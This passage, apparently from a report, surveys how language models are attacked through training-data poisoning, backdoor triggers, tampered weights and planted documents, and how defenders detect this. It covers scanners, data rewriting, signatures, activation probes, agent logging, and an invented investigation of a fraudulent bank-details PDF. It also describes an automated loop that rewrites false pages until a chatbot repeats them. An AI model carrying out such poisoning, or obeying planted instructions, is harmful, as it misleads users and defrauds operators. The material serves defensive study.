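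Governments can see some of what AI companies miss, including classified operations against their enemies and attacks on their own ministries, but they are the least likely to publish it. A ministry that found a backdoor in a military model might keep using the model as a decoy, and one that had planted a backdoor in someone else's model would not disclose it. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to this kind of espionage, though they cover crime reasonably well.

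### Cheaper planting

Automation lowers the cost of publishing large amounts of false or slanted material. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, formatted to help the sites rank well in search engines. More than 250 fake accounts promoted them on X.

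Few real people seem to have read any of it. Anthropic places the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads to new platforms and audiences. The scale suits propaganda aimed at people, but it wouldn't count a chatbot fetching one of the articles to answer a question. Pravda's sites also have few readers, yet Copilot linked to them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that LKM wrote for chatbots, but it is fairly safe to infer that its articles could influence a chatbot on a subject with little other coverage.

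It can also be inferred that attackers could automate the whole process of planting false information. GTG-20006's agents already register domains, set up servers, check whether a defence has caught their work, and revise it until it passes. A similar system could publish a false page, ask a chatbot about the subject, and rewrite the page until the chatbot repeated it. In a war, a government might use such a system to spread false evacuation routes for hundreds of small towns at once, because a chatbot would find few other sources about them. None of the reports above describes such a system.

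Automation would work only where the attacker can see the result quickly, which is possible with web search but not with training. It also wouldn't work against a ministry's internal assistant unless the attacker already had an account that could question it. Automation therefore helps most with attacks that are already easy, and probably does less for an attack like the poisoned coding model in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story.

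### Misleading the attacker's agents

Attackers who rely on agents are also vulnerable to attacks on model outputs. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two university students, ran 13 agents that collected material on a schedule from public websites, including those of the American military. Another system summarised the material, scored it, and presented it in the style of an intelligence report. If an American official had put false information on one of those websites, it might have ended up in the summary. That would have been an attack on model outputs by the definition used here.

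exploit_agent depends on outside text as well, because it learns about flaws from changes in other people's code. A software maker could add harmless changes to an update that look like security fixes, and the agent might waste hours on them. Both ideas are inferences, although Google's search of the web did find one site that tried to trap visiting agents.

Attackers' agents already encounter a lot of unintentionally bad information. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. An agent searching the web for a working exploit would have had to sort through them.

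Some attackers have built in checks against such mistakes. GTG-50020 re-tested what its agents found before relying on it, and the French-speaking activist had agents compare findings from different models. Checks like these should defeat many decoys, because an agent can test a stolen password by trying to log in. They would help much less with false intelligence, because an agent can't test a reported troop movement that way, and two models that have read the same planted page may well give the same wrong answer.

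## How defenders can detect manipulation

An attacker's agent can test a stolen password by logging in, and a clerk can test a payment address by calling the supplier. Few manipulated answers are that easy to check, and nobody has time to verify every answer. Defenders therefore need other signs of manipulation, and where to look for them depends on how the attacker got in.

### Training data

A developer can record where each training document came from, when a crawler collected it, and which models trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep such records in auditable form. The records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a model gives customers a false phone number with web search switched off, the developer can search the training text for that number and list the pages that contain it, with their addresses and dates.

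A match shows only that the model could have learned the number from that page. A search for exact text will miss a page that repeats the same falsehood in other words. For a political slant or a habit of writing insecure code, there is no exact text to search for.

Developers can narrow the search with checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that they save during training. If one checkpoint answers correctly and a later one doesn't, they can concentrate on the text the model was trained on between the two. With 1,000 checkpoints, testing the middle one and halving the range each time takes about ten tests. This works only if the behaviour persists once the model has learned it, and some backdoors fade.

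Filters try to remove poisoned documents before training. They can tolerate a false-alarm rate that would make most detectors unusable. A filter that wrongly discards 0.1% of 260 million harmless documents loses 260,000 of them, but this loss should barely affect the model, and nobody has to investigate each discarded document. As a result, a filter can stop an attack without anybody learning about it. A developer that kept the discarded documents and read a sample could find out who was trying to poison the training data.

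Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a defence that rewrites every training example without trying to identify the poisoned ones. For each example, the software finds similar examples in a collection of harmless text and gives them, along with the original, to a language model, which writes a safe version. The developer then trains on the rewritten set, which should contain few of the original triggers and harmful replies.

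The researchers fine-tuned four public models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on data poisoned in five different ways. Without a defence, the triggers made the models comply with harmful requests 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting the data first cut this to 30.7%, or to 40.2% if the rewriting model saw no harmless examples. In a timing test on one model, rewriting made the whole process take 38.5% longer. Rewriting also helped against poison that needs no trigger. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before poisoning, 72% afterwards, and 33.4% when the researchers had rewritten the poisoned data first.

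These are large improvements, but a backdoor that works 30% of the time is still useful to an attacker. The method never labels an example as poisoned, so it has no false-alarm rate. The equivalent risk is that it damages good examples. Average scores on seven standard tests didn't fall, but those tests wouldn't show whether the rewriting model had changed a detail such as a phone number.

The method also works only if harmful text looks harmful. A page that lists the wrong phone number for a bank looks like any other contact page, so nothing in it would prompt a rewriting model to correct the number. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote only fine-tuning data, and rewriting trillions of tokens of web text would cost vastly more.

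### Signed weights

A checksum reveals that a file has changed, but only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of the original checksum. Digital signatures solve this problem because an intruder who swaps the file can compute a new checksum but can't sign it without the developer's secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the developer signs every checkpoint as well as the finished model, it can also work out at which stage the swap happened.

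Signature checks almost never raise false alarms, except when a download is damaged. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the file. A developer whose training data was poisoned will sign the poisoned model in good faith. Amazon released the version of its Q extension that contained a hacker's instruction, so a signature on that release would have been valid. A signature on a stored file also doesn't cover the copy in a server's memory, which is the one Eclypsium altered.

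A model download can contain ordinary malicious code too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that loading a tampered model file can run an attacker's program. Malware scanners are the right tool for finding such code, but they can't detect behaviour that the model has learned.

### Testing for a rare trigger

A tester who knows nothing about a backdoor could send the model random prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million:

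- chance that one prompt misses it: 0.999999
- chance that *n* prompts all miss it: 0.999999<sup>n</sup>
- prompts needed to bring that chance down to 5%: ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 3 million

The tester therefore needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. A computer can send that many, but the bad answer also has to be recognised. A person reading one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours. A program that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary answers would raise about 3,000 false alarms, while the prompts would contain only three triggers on average. If the backdoor worked on only 8% of attempts, the tester would need about 37 million prompts.

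Auditors who read a random sample of training documents are also unlikely to find the poisoned ones. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set made up roughly one in every million.

However, how rare a trigger is depends on who is using the model. A particular bank's name might appear in one prompt in a million worldwide but in one in 50 at the haulage company. By the same calculation, the company would need to replay only about 150 of its own past questions. An operator may therefore find a backdoor aimed at its own business more easily than the developer could with millions of general prompts.

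### Comparing matched prompts

A tester who suspects that a word or phrase is a trigger can write pairs of prompts that are identical except for that text and compare the answers. CrowdStrike did this to test whether mentioning political subjects changed the code DeepSeek wrote. A few pairs are enough if the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, but far more are needed to detect a small change in how often the model gives bad answers.

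Suppose that a model normally writes vulnerable code 20% of the time, and the tester wants to know whether a phrase raises this to 25%. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means that the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power, which means that it catches a real difference of this size four times out of five. They correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve:

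- combined standard: (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- random variation: 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.3475
- squared difference: 0.05² = 0.0025
- answers needed per group: 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

With 250 answers per group, the tester would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time. Testing many phrases requires still more answers, because some phrases will look suspicious by chance. A tester who tried 120 phrases could compensate by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 120, but would then need about 2,700 answers for each phrase. The answers should also cover many tasks, because a difference found by asking one question 1,100 times might not hold for others.

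As with DeepSeek's code, even a clear difference wouldn't reveal whether the cause was a backdoor or an unintended bias.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that doesn't require testers to guess the trigger. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data:

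1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, 510 times with different settings. In the researchers' tests, backdoored models often reproduced the poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
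4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If the answers suddenly become much more alike, it flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that triggers had on the backdoored models. The model processed the rest of the prompt almost without reference to the trigger, its next words became more predictable, and the answer it would normally have given became less likely. In the main test the formula was:

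score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × unpredictability + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

A low score is suspicious. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The main test used 41 models with up to 14 billion parameters that repeated a hostile sentence when a certain tag was present. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked out a piece of the hostile sentence instead of the tag, which would probably still have made a human reader suspicious. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The scanner found a working trigger in five of these, although one trigger looked nothing like the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a false-alarm figure for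 this test.

The 88% detection rate covers only one backdoor, installed in many ways, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which must have made them easy to memorise. The test doesn't show whether a model would reproduce 250 documents planted among hundreds of millions.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. In an invented example, take a website that offers 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored:

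- real alarms: 88% of 10 ≈ 9
- false alarms if the true rate is 1%: about 100
- false alarms if the true rate is 20%: about 2,000

This is less serious than it would be for most detectors, because the scanner supplies a suspected trigger with each alarm. A person can type in the trigger and see how the model responds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners did worse on their models than the original papers had reported, and their own scanner may also do worse on other models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to meaning, in this case to a user who sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues used knowledge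 of what a backdoor does to try to work out this kind of trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft calls the scanner one component of a defence and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT. It probably wouldn't catch a model that gave the haulage company a false number for its bank, because none of the scanner's test questions is about the bank, so the answers wouldn't change.

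An operator with access to the weights could instead watch for a backdoor becoming active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from finding the trigger. It cites research in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, detected when the model was about to misbehave. They had an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen bad case got a higher score than a randomly chosen good one more than 99% of the time. Halloran and Bhatt cite a later study by Yan and colleagues, who found such detection brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned.

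In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. In models trained to switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger, some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so a defender who turned them off might not disable the backdoor.

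Even a near-perfect detector would probably raise mostly false alarms in use, because triggers are so rare. An automatic response that causes little disruption, such as sending the flagged question to a different model, could still be worthwhile.

### Records and permissions for agents

When an agent follows instructions planted in a page, the evidence is in the record of what it read and did. The most detailed official advice on keeping such records is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

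The agencies want operators to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They also want agents to state where the key parts of an answer came from. An agent shouldn't be able to write to its own logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could remove the evidence.

Logs have their own weaknesses. They are very long, much of the content is repetitive, and some tools act outside the operator's monitoring. Attacks can also look legitimate in the logs. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its normal job, so an investigator would have to ask why the agent approved a payment, as well as whether it had permission.

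The guidance also recommends that agents consider how far to trust each source. The haulage company could label its signed contracts as more reliable than a web page or an incoming email. Labels help a human reviewer, but a model has only learned a tendency to follow them and may not always do so. Labels can also be wrong, since an email from a supplier's real account may come from someone who has stolen the password.

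Limited permissions reduce the damage and can also help with detection. If an agent that handles delivery schedules tries to open the payroll, the system refuses and records the attempt. Such a request has few innocent explanations, so it deserves attention. But this method won't detect an attack that stays within the agent's normal work, such as one that makes it give a clerk a wrong answer.

The agencies want a human to approve actions with serious consequences, and they want the system's designers to decide when approval is necessary. An agent that makes this decision itself could be talked out of asking. Approval works only if the person has something to check. Even with the code in front of them, most of the programmers in the EviLLM study missed the planted flaws. Someone approving a change to a supplier's bank account should see the old number, the new number and the document the new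 one came from, and should confirm the change with the supplier. The agencies also advise checking the critical parts of an output against several sources, but this helps less if the sources have all copied the same false page.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave much the same advice in a separate publication, including minimum permissions, human approval and thorough logging. The joint guidance goes further by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed it wouldn't let an agent make payments. The joint guidance doesn't give figures for how often any of its measures would catch an attack.

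### Investigating a wrong payment address

Suppose the haulage company's AI assistant gives a clerk the wrong bank account for a tyre supplier, and the supplier says it doesn't own the account. The company stops payments to that account, then has to find out whether the cause was a software fault, an honest mistake or fraud. This example is invented.

Before anyone tries to fix the assistant, the investigators save the full text that the model received, including the system prompt, the clerk's question, the earlier conversation, any stored memories, and every passage that the software retrieved. They also record the model's version and settings, and copy any web pages involved, since these may be gone by the next day. They then compare the logged answer with a screenshot from the clerk's computer, in case other software changed the answer before it reached the screen.

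Next, the defenders switch off the agent's ability to send messages or make payments and run the saved context 200 times, because answers vary. The false account appears in 188 answers, so it wasn't a random slip. When they remove all eight retrieved passages and run it another 200 times, the false account appears in none of the answers, so its true rate without the passages is probably below 1.5%.

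If the false account had kept appearing without the passages, the defenders would have examined the system prompt, the stored memories and the weights next. If it had never appeared, they would have checked whether they had saved everything, because a web page or a tool's reply may have changed since the clerk asked.

Defenders remove the assistant's eight source passages one at a time. Removing any of seven makes no difference, but when they remove the eighth, a PDF headed "updated bank details", the assistant no longer gives the false account number. As a further check, they replace the account number in the PDF with another made-up number, and the assistant gives that one instead.

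Removing one passage at a time can mislead when two documents contain the same falsehood, because the assistant will still find it in the other document. If the answer doesn't change, investigators should try each passage by itself, then remove passages in groups.

Comparing model versions helps to rule out tampering with the weights. The investigators give the same context to the version the company used last month and to another developer's model. Both repeat the false account, so the PDF is enough to explain it. If only the newest version had repeated it, the update would also have contributed, though perhaps only by making the model more likely to rely on documents. The comparison requires access to the old version, which the developer may already have withdrawn.

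According to the change logs, somebody uploaded the PDF late on a Sunday from a sales employee's account, on a computer that had never been used with that account before. The first wrong answer came the next morning. Nobody had edited the system prompt, and there had been no software updates that week. This timing makes a stolen password likely, but the employee may have bought a new laptop and uploaded a file that the supplier had sent by mistake. Calling the employee and the supplier should settle which explanation is right.

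Finally, the investigators search the company's other files and the web for the account number, and ask the bank and the supplier's other customers whether they have seen it. They find that two other haulage companies have the same PDF in their document stores, with different suppliers' names at the top, which makes an honest mistake very hard to believe.

The investigators have good answers to the first four of the five questions, but they still don't know who did it. The bank can identify the account holder to the police, but criminals often use accounts that belong to other people. The whole investigation depended on the company's logs of which passages the assistant retrieved. Without them, the investigators would have had only a wrong number and a model that might not repeat it.

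### Sharing reports

The haulage company got its best evidence of fraud from two other victims, and finding them was partly luck. A shared reporting system would make such matches routine. The most widely used common vocabulary, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, lets two companies see that they are describing the same technique, but not that they have received the same PDF. According to the joint guidance, ATLAS also concentrates on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. The guidance notes that industry reports mostly cover the misuse of AI platforms, and recommends that operators, AI developers and governments compile threat information together.

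Banerjee and Aarne propose an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, which the US Department of Homeland Security would help to set up. Several other American industries already have such centres, through which competing companies warn one another about attacks. In this one, frontier AI developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence. A developer that found poisoned pages in its training data could warn the others before their next training run. The centre would be much less useful against fraud through retrieved documents than against attacks on training data and weights, because the haulage company, the tyre supplier and the bank wouldn't be members.

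The American government set up related bodies in 2026, mostly for purposes other than detecting manipulation. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security vulnerabilities. According to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the aim was to use AI to find and patch these vulnerabilities. Patching doesn't address manipulation such as a false account number in a PDF.

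EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that in November an American AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, meaning attacks that use AI as a tool. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection for sharing information about threats, was then close to expiring. The agency CISA, which had helped write the guidance on agents, wasn't part of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts worried the group would find it harder to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

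A reporting system for attacks on model outputs would need to accept cases that involve no break-in. Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that its reward programme did not cover misleading AI answers. To be useful to others, a report should include the planted text, its location and date, the model's version, and how many repetitions of the question produced the bad answer. Companies may not want to share this much, because it can embarrass them or reveal customers' data.

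Sharing also can't help with attacks that nobody has noticed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which government teams test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison frontier models. If the testers recorded everything they planted, the share that the developers' staff found would measure the detection rate for a frontier model. The tests of scanning and rewriting described above used models with no more than 14 billion parameters.
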